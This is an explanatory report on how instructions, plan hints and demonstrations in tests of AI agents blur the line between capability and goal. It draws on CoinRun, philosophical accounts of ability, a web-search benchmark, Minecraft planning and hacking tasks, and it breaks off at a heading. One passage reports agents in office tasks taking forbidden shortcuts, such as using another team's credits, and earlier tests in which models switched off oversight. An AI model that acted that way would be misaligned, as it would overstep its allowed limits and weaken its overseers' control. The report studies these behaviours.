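# How instructions and demonstrations supply plans, hints and task knowledge in tests of what AI agents can do

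## The instructed test and the ways outside help enters it

In an instructed test, the tester tells an AI agent to bring about a specific outcome and counts how often it succeeds. Researchers use these tests to measure what agents can do, and also to interpret what an agent does in an *uninstructed run*, where it works in the same environment but nobody asks for that outcome. If an agent rarely produces the outcome unasked but readily does so when told to, the natural interpretation is that it was able to all along and lacked only the goal.

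How far that reading holds depends on what the tester wrote. Some testers state only the goal, and the agent has to work out how to reach it. Many also list the steps, name the right program, mention a fact the agent would otherwise have had to discover, or include a solved example. Part of the credit for a success then belongs to whoever wrote the prompt, and the success is weaker evidence of what the agent could have done without that help.

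### What an agent consists of

A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a given text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for a model that surrounding software runs in a loop, so that it can work in several steps and adjust its approach to the results. Engineers call that software a harness or scaffold. *Tools* are the operations it makes available to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools.

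*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated world of blocks in which the loop is easy to see. The model reasons in free text and then writes an action, such as a command to measure a block. The environment returns a slightly unreliable reading of the block's height, and the model reasons again, continuing in this way until it has built the tower.

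The model receives text from several sources. The developer writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that apply before the user types anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that in September 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added a passage to one model's system prompt telling it never to describe news from after the end of its training data as unverified or as rumours. The user's request comes after the system prompt, and the scaffold may use a template to combine the two with tool output.

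A prompt can also contain *demonstrations* (or few-shot examples), which are worked examples placed before the task. They convey a format or a method, and sometimes more than their author intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of unknown variables and then works out a sum. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but the examples had taught it to ask at least one question. When the sum was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it asked what 6 was before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

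In an *ablation*, researchers repeat an experiment with one part removed and the rest unchanged, to see how much that part contributed. Rerunning Gopher without the ten dialogues would be an ablation of the demonstrations.

### Ability or goal: the CoinRun agent

The problem that instructed tests address is older than language-model agents. Its best-known illustration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a small figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random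 places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent can miss the coin because it dies or gets stuck, which is a failure of capability. It can also play well but head for the wrong place, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. To see what the agent was heading for, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving to the right.

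Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and added an ablation in which they made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had collected coins only by bumping into them on its way. The raw score is misleading without such a comparison. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

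The agent could plainly jump and dodge, but it is unclear whether it could fetch a coin from the middle of a level. Langosco and colleagues allow that such an agent might not recognise the coin in an unfamiliar spot, in which case it could not fetch it on purpose. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents did far better. This shows how little training it takes to learn the intended goal, but not whether the original agent could have fetched the coin. Nobody could test that by asking the original agent to fetch it, because the agent took in only pixels and had no way to receive a request.

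Later work has made the behaviour of such agents look less erratic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including many that no agent had trained on. A single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. Ability hardly affects these comparisons because the agents can reach one object about as easily as another, whereas the tasks that people set for language-model agents are seldom so similar in difficulty.

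### Telling the agent to try

A language-model agent reads instructions, so a tester can give it a new goal in one sentence and run the experiment that CoinRun did not allow. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the agent's goal. In their mazes, the model's moves got worse as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, though its assigned goal stayed the same. The experiment is meant to separate these two explanations by telling the agent outright to pursue the goal. If the agent still fails, it probably lacked the ability. If it now succeeds, it was already able to reach the goal but had not been pursuing it.

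A common view of capability supports this reasoning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and an explicit order seems a good way to make it try. There is also evidence that a stated goal changes what models do. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied 12 features of 11 test environments across 23 models. A goal in the system prompt was among the features that most affected how often the models took actions people would disapprove of.

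An uninstructed run measures what researchers call propensity, which is what a model tends to choose rather than what it can do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven office-like tasks for agents working at a computer terminal. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. Taking credits from another team would solve the problem, but the prompt does not ask for that, and the rules forbid it in most versions of the task. Across ten models and 1,680 runs, agents took shortcuts of this kind 86 times (5.1% of runs). Earlier tests had shown that models can switch off oversight when prompted to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that those tests leave open whether a model would choose to do so when it had an ordinary alternative.

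The weak point of the instructed test is the word "try", because the philosophical account doesn't limit what a tester may say to get the agent to try. Shah and colleagues offer a more practical definition, which they call provisional: a model is capable of a task if somebody can quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance by prompt engineering or a little extra training. But prompt engineering can mean anything from a one-line request to a two-page manual.

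Shah and colleagues run into the difficulty in a toy example, an assistant that picks flights by weighing cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. They admit that what quick tuning should include is a "thorny question", and settle on letting the tuner reset the three weights. By that rule the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight but incapable of choosing the one with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for them. If the tuner could also add a feature, the assistant would be capable of both. Whether the same assistant counts as capable therefore depends on what the tester may supply.

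### Goal specification and hint

The prompt has to state what outcome counts as success, which constraints apply and how the tester will check the result. This part of the prompt is the *goal specification*. A *hint* is anything beyond this that narrows down how to reach the outcome. A *plan hint* gives subgoals, their order or the method, while a *knowledge hint* gives a fact, a choice of tool or a procedure from the task's field. A *goal-only instruction* has a full goal specification and no hints.

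A goal specification can be long without containing a hint. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, and cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader checks only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. The path for saving the script is part of the goal specification, whereas a path showing the agent where to find a faulty file would be a knowledge hint. Phrases therefore have to be classified by their function in the task, because a specification and a hint can look alike.

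*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), which analyses knowledge and capability in terms of the work needed to get a right answer, gives a formal counterpart of the hint. Sunehag holds the task and the system fixed and changes only the additional input. The change counts as *assistance* if the system then reaches the target with less work, or does better on the same budget. In the paper's example, the input for a code-repair task names the faulty function but gives no patch. The system still has to write the repair, but it no longer has to find the faulty function.

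Giving an AI system a plan helps it more than it may seem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the ability to form plans for achieving goals in its definition of an AI agent, so a tester who writes out the plan has done some of the work that makes the system an agent.

Hints can also come from outside the user's instruction, such as from the system prompt, a tool's description, or a plan that the scaffold writes and passes to the model. Sunehag counts the scaffold's plan as the system's own work if the evaluator defines the system as the model and scaffold together, and as input if the system is the model alone. When comparing instructed and uninstructed runs, an evaluator can more simply check whether the agent had the same help in both. A tool description that the agent sees on every run is part of its ordinary circumstances, but the same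 description is a hint if the tester includes it only in the instructed prompt.

### An invented example: the failed backup

The following case and its figures are invented. A company has trained an agent to protect data. An administrator asks it to install the pending security updates on a server and doesn't mention backups. While the agent is working, the nightly backup of the customer database fails and an error appears in the log. The agent repairs the backup in 18 of 100 such runs.

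The company wants to know what happened in the other 82 runs. As with the CoinRun player, either the goal from training did not carry over to the new setting, or the agent did not know how to repair a backup. To find out which, a tester resets the server to the same starting state and runs two instructed tests of 100 runs each. Both prompts begin with the request to install the updates, then continue as follows.

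| Goal-only instruction | Hinted instruction | What the phrase is |
|---|---|---|
| "Before you finish, make sure the backup server holds a complete backup of the customer database from tonight." | "Before you finish, make sure the backup server holds a complete backup of the customer database from tonight." | Goal specification (outcome) |
| "Do not stop the database or delete older backups." | "Do not stop the database or delete older backups." | Goal specification (constraints) |
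| "A script will restore the newest backup on a spare machine and check that no table is missing." | "A script will restore the newest backup on a spare machine and check that no table is missing." | Goal specification (how the tester checks) |
| (nothing) | "First read the backup log. Correct any fault you find there, then run the backup again, and finish with a trial restore." | Plan hint (steps and their order) |
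| (nothing) | "The program for all of this is dbkeep." | Knowledge hint (choice of tool) |

With the goal-only instruction the agent repairs the backup in 20 of 100 runs. With the hinted instruction it does so in 90.

The goal-only prompt does not include the fact that the backup has failed, so the agent still has to find that out. It does draw attention to backups, as any instruction to secure one would. The hinted prompt has the same required result, constraints and check. The tester has added only a list of steps and the name of a program, neither of which the agent had in the uninstructed runs.

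Both tests told the agent plainly what to achieve, so both have some claim to show what it can do when it tries. It is less clear which figure, 20 or 90, describes the ability of the agent that was installing updates when the backup failed. If it is 90, the 18 unprompted repairs suggest that the agent could nearly always have saved the backup but mostly left it alone, whereas if it is 20, they suggest that the agent did about as much as it could. The choice affects any measure that rates behaviour against ability, such as the goal-directedness score of Everitt and colleagues. It also bears on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's distinction between effective ability, where some act open to the agent would bring about the outcome, and transparent ability, where the agent also knows which act that is.

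## Carrying out a plan and finding one: what success under instruction proves

Whether the agent in the backup example "could have" saved the data is an old kind of question. Philosophers usually ask it about people, often to decide whether somebody deserves blame for what they did not do. A common starting point is G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), which separates the actions we could do if we chose from those we could not do even if we chose. Later writers developed the idea into the *conditional analysis* of ability:

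*S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried.*

Moore himself used the verb "choose". According to Kittle's *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (2023), philosophers replaced it with "try" in the 1960s, when they extended the analysis from free will to abilities in general.

An instructed test checks this conditional by experiment. Trying to do X requires some idea of how to do it, and the analysis doesn't specify where the agent should get that idea. Kittle quotes the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's definition of trying to do something as doing, for that purpose, "whatever one takes to be needed". Two people who try equally hard to open a safe will do different things if they have different beliefs about how it opens. A tester who changes an agent's beliefs about the method therefore changes what the agent does when it tries.

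### Maisy's safe

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. It seems plain that she can't open it. But she can dial 448-961-5237, and dialling that number opens the safe, so in one sense she can open it.

These two senses of "can" are the transparent and effective abilities mentioned earlier. Schwarz first defines them, roughly, in terms of intentions:

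- *Effective ability:* there is some intention the agent could form that would cause it to do X.
- *Transparent ability:* there is some intention the agent could form that would cause it to do X, and the agent knows that this intention would do so, provided that X is in its power at all.

Maisy could intend to dial 448-961-5237, so she has the effective ability. She lacks the transparent ability because she doesn't know that this is the number to dial. Schwarz describes her problem as a lack of "plain old information".

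The proviso about X being in the agent's power deals with a different sort of ignorance. Dotty is in a room with one unlocked door, which she believes is locked. She doesn't know that deciding to open it would work, but she can still open it, because she knows what she would have to do if it can be opened at all. Schwarz then changes the room so that it has three doors. Only one is unlocked, and trying a wrong door sets off an alarm and locks the right one. Dotty can now leave only by luck, so she no longer has the transparent ability.

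The conditional analysis handles luck badly. If 448-961-5237 happened to be the first number Maisy would try, she would open the safe if she tried, so by Moore's standard she can open it. Schwarz thinks this verdict is wrong, at least for the sense of "can" that matters when we ask what somebody ought to do. The analysis also has trouble with agents that cannot bring themselves to try. In an example Kittle takes from Keith Lehrer, Larry would take a red candy if he tried, but a pathological aversion to red candy makes him unable to try. This second problem is less serious for instructed tests, because they are meant to show what an agent would achieve if its motives were different.

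Schwarz connects transparent ability with advice. Someone who knows the combination could sensibly advise Maisy to dial 448-961-5237, but advising her to open the safe would be pointless because she wouldn't know how. We also wouldn't blame her for leaving it shut, even if opening it would have prevented a tragedy. The same sense of "can" applies when evaluators ask whether an agent left something undone because it lacked the goal. Inaction is a sign of indifference only if the agent would have known what to do, or how to find out, had it cared.

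### What handing over the combination changes

Once somebody tells Maisy the combination, she opens the safe whenever she likes. Her fingers and the safe are the same as before. What she has gained is knowledge, and that knowledge was the missing part of the transparent ability, so telling her the number created the ability. Her success is excellent evidence of what she can do from now on. About Maisy an hour earlier, it confirms only that she could have dialled the right digits. (The case would be different if she had known the number and it had slipped her mind, but it takes separate tests to tell a reminder from new information.)

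The fact that the combination was the right one all along is of no use to Maisy until she knows it. Schwarz points out in a footnote that "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" sounds, on its most natural reading, just as false as "Maisy can open the safe".

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, reach a similar result with an example that is easier to put into numbers. Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons. Exactly one wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. She can press any button, but it would be odd to say without qualification that she is able to win. The oddity is clearer if the buttons are in a falling aeroplane, where one turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot and Lizzie calls out "I can!", they will have good reason to be angry when they learn she would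 be guessing.

Mandelkern and colleagues therefore revise the conditional analysis. On their version, S can do X if there is some *practically available* action such that S would do X if S tried it. An action normally counts as available only if the agent knows it is a way of doing or avoiding X. Lizzie can press button seven, but doing so is not available to her as a way of winning.

If we tested Lizzie many times, with a new winning button each time, she would succeed in about 1% of trials when told only to win, and in practically all of them when told to win by pressing the button that the tester names. When an agent is told only the goal, its success rate is roughly the chance that it finds a workable method multiplied by the chance that it carries that method out. A complete plan hint sets the first chance to one. By this arithmetic, the backup agent's 20 successes without hints and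 90 with them would mean that it finds a workable method in about 22% of runs, assuming that it carries out its own plans as well as the tester's.

A test with a hint still measures skill the agent had before the hint. Mandelkern and colleagues allow an *objective* reading of "can", which takes into account facts the agent doesn't know. In their example, Smith, an expert darts player, and Susie, a small child, are using darts that are slightly heavier than usual, and neither has noticed. On this reading, Smith can hit the bullseye and just has to compensate for the weight. It is not clearly true that Susie can, because there is nothing she could try that would reliably get the dart there. If someone told both players about the weight, Smith would presumably start hitting the bullseye and Susie would go on missing, because of a difference in skill that existed before the hint.

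Boylan, one of the three philosophers, has since looked more closely at what we hold fixed when we say that somebody could have done something. In *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, Boylan (2024) imagines two hikers who need to get back to camp. One remembers the route, but it involves jumping a chasm and both hikers are too tired. The one who remembers can truthfully say "I don't know where to go", since the route is useless to them now. That hiker can also truthfully say "I do know where to go, but we're too tired to make the jump." The first statement is about what Boylan calls *indicative* ability, which holds all the actual facts fixed. The second is about *subjunctive* ability, which sets some of them aside, in this case the tiredness.

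There is also a shortcut through the forest, but neither hiker knows where it is. It isn't true on any reading that they know where to go to reach it. Boylan concludes from cases like this that the subjunctive reading can set aside facts about our bodies and surroundings but keeps our actual knowledge fixed. Boylan is writing about English sentences, such as "she knows how to ski", and applying the point to software agents goes beyond that, but it suggests a useful rule for testers. Testers who extend a short time limit or repair a broken connection have removed an obstacle, and can still learn what the agent's own knowledge would have let it do. If they add knowledge to the prompt, they are testing a better-informed agent.

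### Capability under some prompt or other

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning by tying capability to what a model would do if it "tried". They count a model as trying to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which they propose to check by altering the input. They do not assume that models have intentions.

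Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who asks for 23 + 34 and a model that answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". If the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer is correct but will no longer change with the numbers, so they do not count it as an attempt at addition.

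They identify the model with the function that its trained parameters compute. Everything else, including the wording of the prompt, belongs to the *background conditions*, like the lighting in a room where somebody is inspecting vases for forgeries. A model has a capability if, under *some* set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They say that a fair comparison of two models should test each under the conditions that suit it best, even if this means using different prompts.

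Requiring the model to be trying keeps this account of capability from being too generous. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks each piece of its output at random. It could produce any answer, but they see little interest in asking what it is capable of. Effective ability is similarly easy for a language model to have, because some text it could write would nearly always accomplish the task. Harding and Sharadin also exclude "gerrymandered" conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, which the model merely repeats.

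Reading out a combination that the prompt has just stated comes close to this excluded case, but following a method that the prompt explains does not. Suppose the user tells the model to add by starting with the units, carrying if necessary, and then doing the tens. The answer still changes with the numbers and does not depend on whether the prompt uses "plus" or "+". The model passes the test for trying, and its success counts towards a capability to add, even if it could not add without the explanation. Harding and Sharadin do not discuss prompts that supply a method. They accept demonstrations, which they think help get the model to try the right task. They also accept chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, and they think this raises its chance of success once it is trying.

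So Harding and Sharadin's general definition would probably favour the hinted figure whenever it is higher. This is reasonable if the question is what the model can do under the best conditions anyone can arrange. But they also describe narrower, *deployment-specific* abilities. To assess one, the evaluator holds fixed whatever will be fixed where people actually use the model, and varies only what could vary there. A claim about what an agent could have done in an uninstructed run is deployment-specific. Nobody writes a plan into the prompt in such a run, so their account favours the goal-only test for these claims.

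They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, which is relevant to hints. Inexperienced programmers may be able to use a model to create malware that the model could not create alone. When a tester supplies the plan and the agent carries it out, the result is direct evidence of what the two can do together.

### The drawer

Someone might object that if the combination was on a card in a nearby drawer, Maisy could already have opened the safe by following a longer plan: search the desk, read the card and dial the number. On this view, telling her the combination only saved time. Software agents are often in this position, since they can list the installed programs, read the manuals and try a command to see what happens.

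The objection is partly right, because transparent ability can include the ability to find things out. If Maisy knows that people tend to keep combinations in drawers, then deciding to open the safe will lead her to search the desk. Schwarz's definition doesn't require her to know the digits in advance. This is also why Schwarz needs the alarm in the three-door example. Without it, Dotty could try each door in turn.

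However, a drawer doesn't help Maisy if she would never think of opening it. She could open it, just as she could dial the right digits, without knowing that this leads to the open safe. To learn whether she would look, a tester has to ask her to open the safe, leave the card where it is and give her time. Reading the number out to her can't show whether she would have searched, because it makes the search unnecessary. The objection therefore predicts that an agent that could have found the method itself should succeed in a goal-only test, where it is told only what to achieve and has the same tools and time as in the uninstructed run.

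In a looser sense, "can" covers whatever a person could still learn to do. Schwarz accepts that we might say Charley can play the piano, although he has never had a lesson, if we mean that he would learn with practice. In another footnote, someone making a video asks a friend to recite the first ten digits of π, and the friend replies, "Sure. What are they?" That answer is fine when the other person is about to supply the digits, but in an uninstructed run nobody supplies the missing information.

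### Poor testing conditions

An agent may also fail a goal-only test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that passing or failing a single test does not prove that a capacity is present or absent. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They think researchers who study language models guard against being misled by success but neglect the risk of being misled by failure.

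Some of their examples involve demands unrelated to the capacity being tested. They describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Too little computation can also hide an ability, since a model that fails a problem when it has to answer immediately may solve it when it can reason at length.

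Millière and Rathkopf also describe a study which found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Not every hint can be defended as merely a decent testing condition. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand *auxiliary* only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested, and whether planning is independent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Working out when to use a program may well be auxiliary if the question is whether an agent can operate it, but working out the steps is part of the capacity if the question is whether the agent could have reached the outcome unasked. Lampinen's examples were fair because they gave the models roughly what the human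 participants already had, whereas an instructed test has to match the uninstructed run, where the agent had no list of steps.

It is not always clear which skills belong to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over puzzles in which a model has to continue a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that models that did well with the normal alphabet did worse with a shuffled one, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do poorly without a tool. Both sides accepted the drop in performance but disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability.

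Testers can deal with many of these problems without giving hints. They can allow more time for reasoning, make sure the tools work and state the required format clearly. They can also vary the wording, as in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which keeps the logical form of a problem fixed while changing how it is presented. If an agent fails under one wording but succeeds under another, the failure probably doesn't show a lack of ability. If it keeps failing despite these changes, the evidence of a real limitation is much stronger. Failure despite a complete and correct plan is stronger evidence still, because the agent didn't have to find the method itself.

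### What each kind of success supports

A reliable *hinted success* supports the claim that the agent can bring about the outcome in this environment when given this hint. The outcome was therefore achievable with the tools available, and the agent can carry out a plan of this kind once it has one. The result does not show whether the agent would have found the plan, or the missing fact, if it had pursued the goal without the hint.

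A reliable *goal-only success* supports the stronger claim that the agent can bring about the outcome using what it already knows and what it can find out on the spot. If the starting state, tools, time and standing instructions match those of the uninstructed run, the agent could have done the same there, in the transparent sense, had it been pursuing that outcome. The instruction does tell the agent that somebody wants the outcome, and it may suggest that the outcome is possible. The example of Dotty's single door is a reason to think that this information is harmless, because telling her that the door will open corrects a false belief, but she already knew how to open a door.

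Both claims depend on the word "reliable", but many agents succeed only some of the time. Boylan describes Carol, who hits the dartboard on half of her throws. It seems wrong to say either that she is able to hit it or that she isn't. When an agent succeeds in 20% of goal-only runs, reporting that rate is more accurate than saying the agent could or could not do the task.

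## Instructions that state the steps

When the prompt contains a complete plan, the agent doesn't have to find a method. How much this helps depends on how many other methods the agent might have tried first, which we can count in a small task.

### How much a plan tells the agent

Suppose an agent has four tools and must make three tool calls in the right order. It may use a tool more than once, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, and only one of them works. An agent that picks a sequence at random succeeds about 1.6% of the time. If the prompt names the right sequence, an agent that can operate the tools succeeds every time. Information theory measures this help in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Getting from 64 possibilities to one takes six halvings, so the tester has supplied 6 bits.

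Retries make the plan less valuable. With 64 independent tries, a random guesser succeeds with probability 1 − (63/64)^64, or about 63%. An agent that remembers what it has already tried never needs more than 64 tries, and needs 32.5 on average. If the environment also shows after each call whether that call was right, the agent can work out the steps one at a time and will finish within 12 calls. But if one wrong call ruins the run, as with the alarm in Schwarz's three-door room, the agent has only one guess, so its chance of success is 1.6% without the plan and nearly 100% with it.

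Incomplete plans supply fewer bits. Naming only the first tool supplies 2 bits, because it leaves 16 possible sequences. Saying that no tool is needed twice supplies about 1.4, because it leaves 24. Longer tasks allow many more sequences, such as 100 million for eight steps with ten tools, but the tester can still write the correct one on a single line.

A language model trained on many accounts of repairing backups will try the sensible sequences first rather than guess uniformly. If it would have chosen the right method with probability *p*, telling it the method supplies −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that gets the method right half the time receives only 1 bit. The agent in the backup example found a workable method in about 22% of its runs, so the tester's hints gave it roughly 2.2 bits. The same list of steps can therefore be a great help to one model and almost no help to another. To find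 out how much the list helps a particular model, a tester has to run the same task with and without it.

### Questions that give away the route

In tests of web search, the wording of a question can spell out the route to its answer, so a plan can easily get into the prompt unnoticed. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Deep Search* that many search benchmarks have this flaw, and they built a benchmark called WebDetective to avoid it.

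Their main example has three wordings, all with the same answer, the Australian former footballer Graham Cornes:

- *With a path hint:* "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?"
- *With a specification hint:* the question asks for a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007.
- *Without hints:* "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"

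A path hint, which is a plan hint in this report's terms, states the chain of reasoning in the question. The agent looks up the brother, then the brother's stepmother, then her husband, without having to decide which relative to look up next. A specification hint lists attributes that together identify the answer, so the agent can filter candidates until one fits.

A tester cannot always remove a specification hint from the goal specification. If a question identifies its target only by a list of attributes, removing the list leaves nothing to identify the target. In the Cornes example the attributes are unnecessary, because "father of Kane Cornes" already determines the answer.

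Rewording alone would not have made the agents search, because an ordinary encyclopedia may name the father on Kane's page. Song and colleagues therefore took questions that a single Wikipedia link answers, removed that link, and looked for the shortest remaining chain of links to the answer. They also masked pages in their private copy of Wikipedia so that an agent could discover each person in the chain only by visiting the previous person's page. Kane's page leads to Kane's brother Chad, Chad's to their stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's to Graham.

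Song and colleagues then tested each candidate question on a language model, Qwen3-235B. They kept a question only if the model could not answer it from memory, could answer it with the full chain of evidence, and failed if any piece was missing. Two researchers reviewed about 450 of the surviving questions by hand and accepted 200. Just over half of these need two links, and most of the others need three.

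Song and colleagues ran 25 models on the 200 questions, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question. OpenAI's o3-Pro scored highest, with 56.0% correct, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 both reached 50.5%. These are all 2025 models, so the scores don't show what current ones can do. Some runs clearly failed because the model did not take the next step. One model learned that Chad was Kane's brother but declared the search futile without opening Chad's page.

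GPT-5 also got many questions wrong when it had the facts it needed. For each link that a model had not found by searching, Song and colleagues tested whether it already knew the fact, with a fill-in question such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___?". They counted a model as having sufficient knowledge if the pages it had visited, together with the facts it could supply when probed, covered the whole chain, or if the visited pages supported the answer by some other route. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly.

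The probes themselves give hints, because a probe about Kane's brother prompts the model to think about him, which the hint-free question does not. In a separate test, Song and colleagues gave each model the question again, along with the relevant pages it had visited, and checked whether it could fill the remaining gaps from memory. Models often could not, although they had supplied the same facts when probed for them one at a time. A model can evidently know each link without knowing which links to put together.

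Song and colleagues conclude that today's systems excel at following a given path and fail when they have to discover one. The low scores support the claim about discovering paths, but the claim about following them rests on models' good results on older benchmarks, which use different questions and no masked pages. They didn't test the same 25 models on versions of the 200 questions with path hints, so the study doesn't measure how much removing the hints lowered the score.

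The checking procedure comes closest to such a comparison. The 200 questions were selected so that Qwen3-235B could answer all of them when given the evidence. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which had to search for the evidence itself, answered 21.5%. This drop overstates the value of the route, because the selection guaranteed the 100% score and because the model received the actual sentences from each page as well as the order in which to read them.

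### Subgoals and shopping lists in Minecraft

An experiment in the video game Minecraft varies the help given on a fixed set of tasks. Players gather raw materials and combine them into tools, which they need to gather rarer materials. In *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, Leung, Wang and Shen (2025) extracted the game's recipes from its wiki and recipe files. For a given task, such as "craft a diamond axe", their system produces two aids for the language model that writes the plan. The *goal tree* breaks the task into subgoals, breaks those into further subgoals, and so on. The *materials list* gives the total quantity of every material and tool required.

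They removed each aid in turn for 66 tasks and three models, and checked whether each resulting plan would achieve its task if carried out. The table gives the share that would.

| Model | Neither aid | Goal tree only | Materials list only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 32% | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 26% | 22% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 | 32% | 37% | 95% | 83% |

At first sight, nearly all the benefit came from stating the quantities, and stating the subgoals didn't help. The goal tree alone cut Llama's score by more than half, and Gemma did worse with the materials list and goal tree together than with the materials list alone.

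But the materials list is also partly a plan. Leung and colleagues compute it by adding up what every subgoal in the goal tree requires, so it includes the intermediate tools. For a diamond axe, the list contains a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, which is close to a list of the subgoals. It also includes the totals, which the model would have to calculate itself from the goal tree.

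The plans suggest that arithmetic was the main difficulty. Without either aid, Llama's plan for the diamond axe began much like the successful one: chop wood, make planks, sticks and a crafting table, then a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one. But it made four sticks at the start instead of eight, so it had to make more later. The models could already produce roughly the right steps in the right order, so a hint about the order could add little.

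Leung and colleagues also had a separate program carry out the plans in the game. Llama completed none of the runs on the diamond tasks with no aids, and 66% of runs on the same tasks with both aids. That is well below the 100% that Llama's plans scored on paper, which gives an idea of how often a correct plan can still fail in the game.

### Guided and unguided hacking tasks

Few benchmarks publish results with and without guidance for the same tasks. One exception is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In each task, the agent has to exploit a security flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. In *unguided* mode, the agent receives the task description and the files. In *subtask* mode, it answers a series of intermediate questions, the last of which asks for the flag.

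In a task involving one-time passwords, the agent first has to say which file contains the account credentials. Later questions cover the file with the flaw that lets an attacker bypass the password, the vulnerable operator in that file, and the type of value that exploits it. The questions don't give the answers, but they reveal that one of the files leaks credentials and that the password check has a particular kind of flaw, both of which a competitor would have had to discover.

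In single attempts, the guidance made little difference. GPT-4o improved from 12.5% to 17.5% and Llama 3.1 405B from 7.5% to 15.0%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the largest of these changes is three tasks. Across all eight models, agents captured 31 flags in 320 attempts without guidance and 35 in 320 attempts with it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two strongest models in four scaffolds, with three attempts per task. Guidance never lowered the score and usually raised it. In one scaffold, it raised GPT-4o's score from 10% to 20% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 20.0% to 27.5%. Claude solved nothing that had taken a human team more than 11 minutes without guidance, but with guidance in that scaffold it solved a task that had taken the fastest human team over two hours.

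The two modes also allow different numbers of steps. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided agent had five for each subtask, or 25 in the password example. The extra steps may explain some of the improvement. But a guided agent could not use steps saved on an easy subtask for a hard one, which may explain some of the losses.

These models are old, and newer work tends to use the benchmark without the intermediate questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for instance, uses a version labelled "hard" and scores only the final flag. This better measures what an agent can do alone, but it doesn't show how much the intermediate questions would have helped.

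### Plans that agents already have, or ignore

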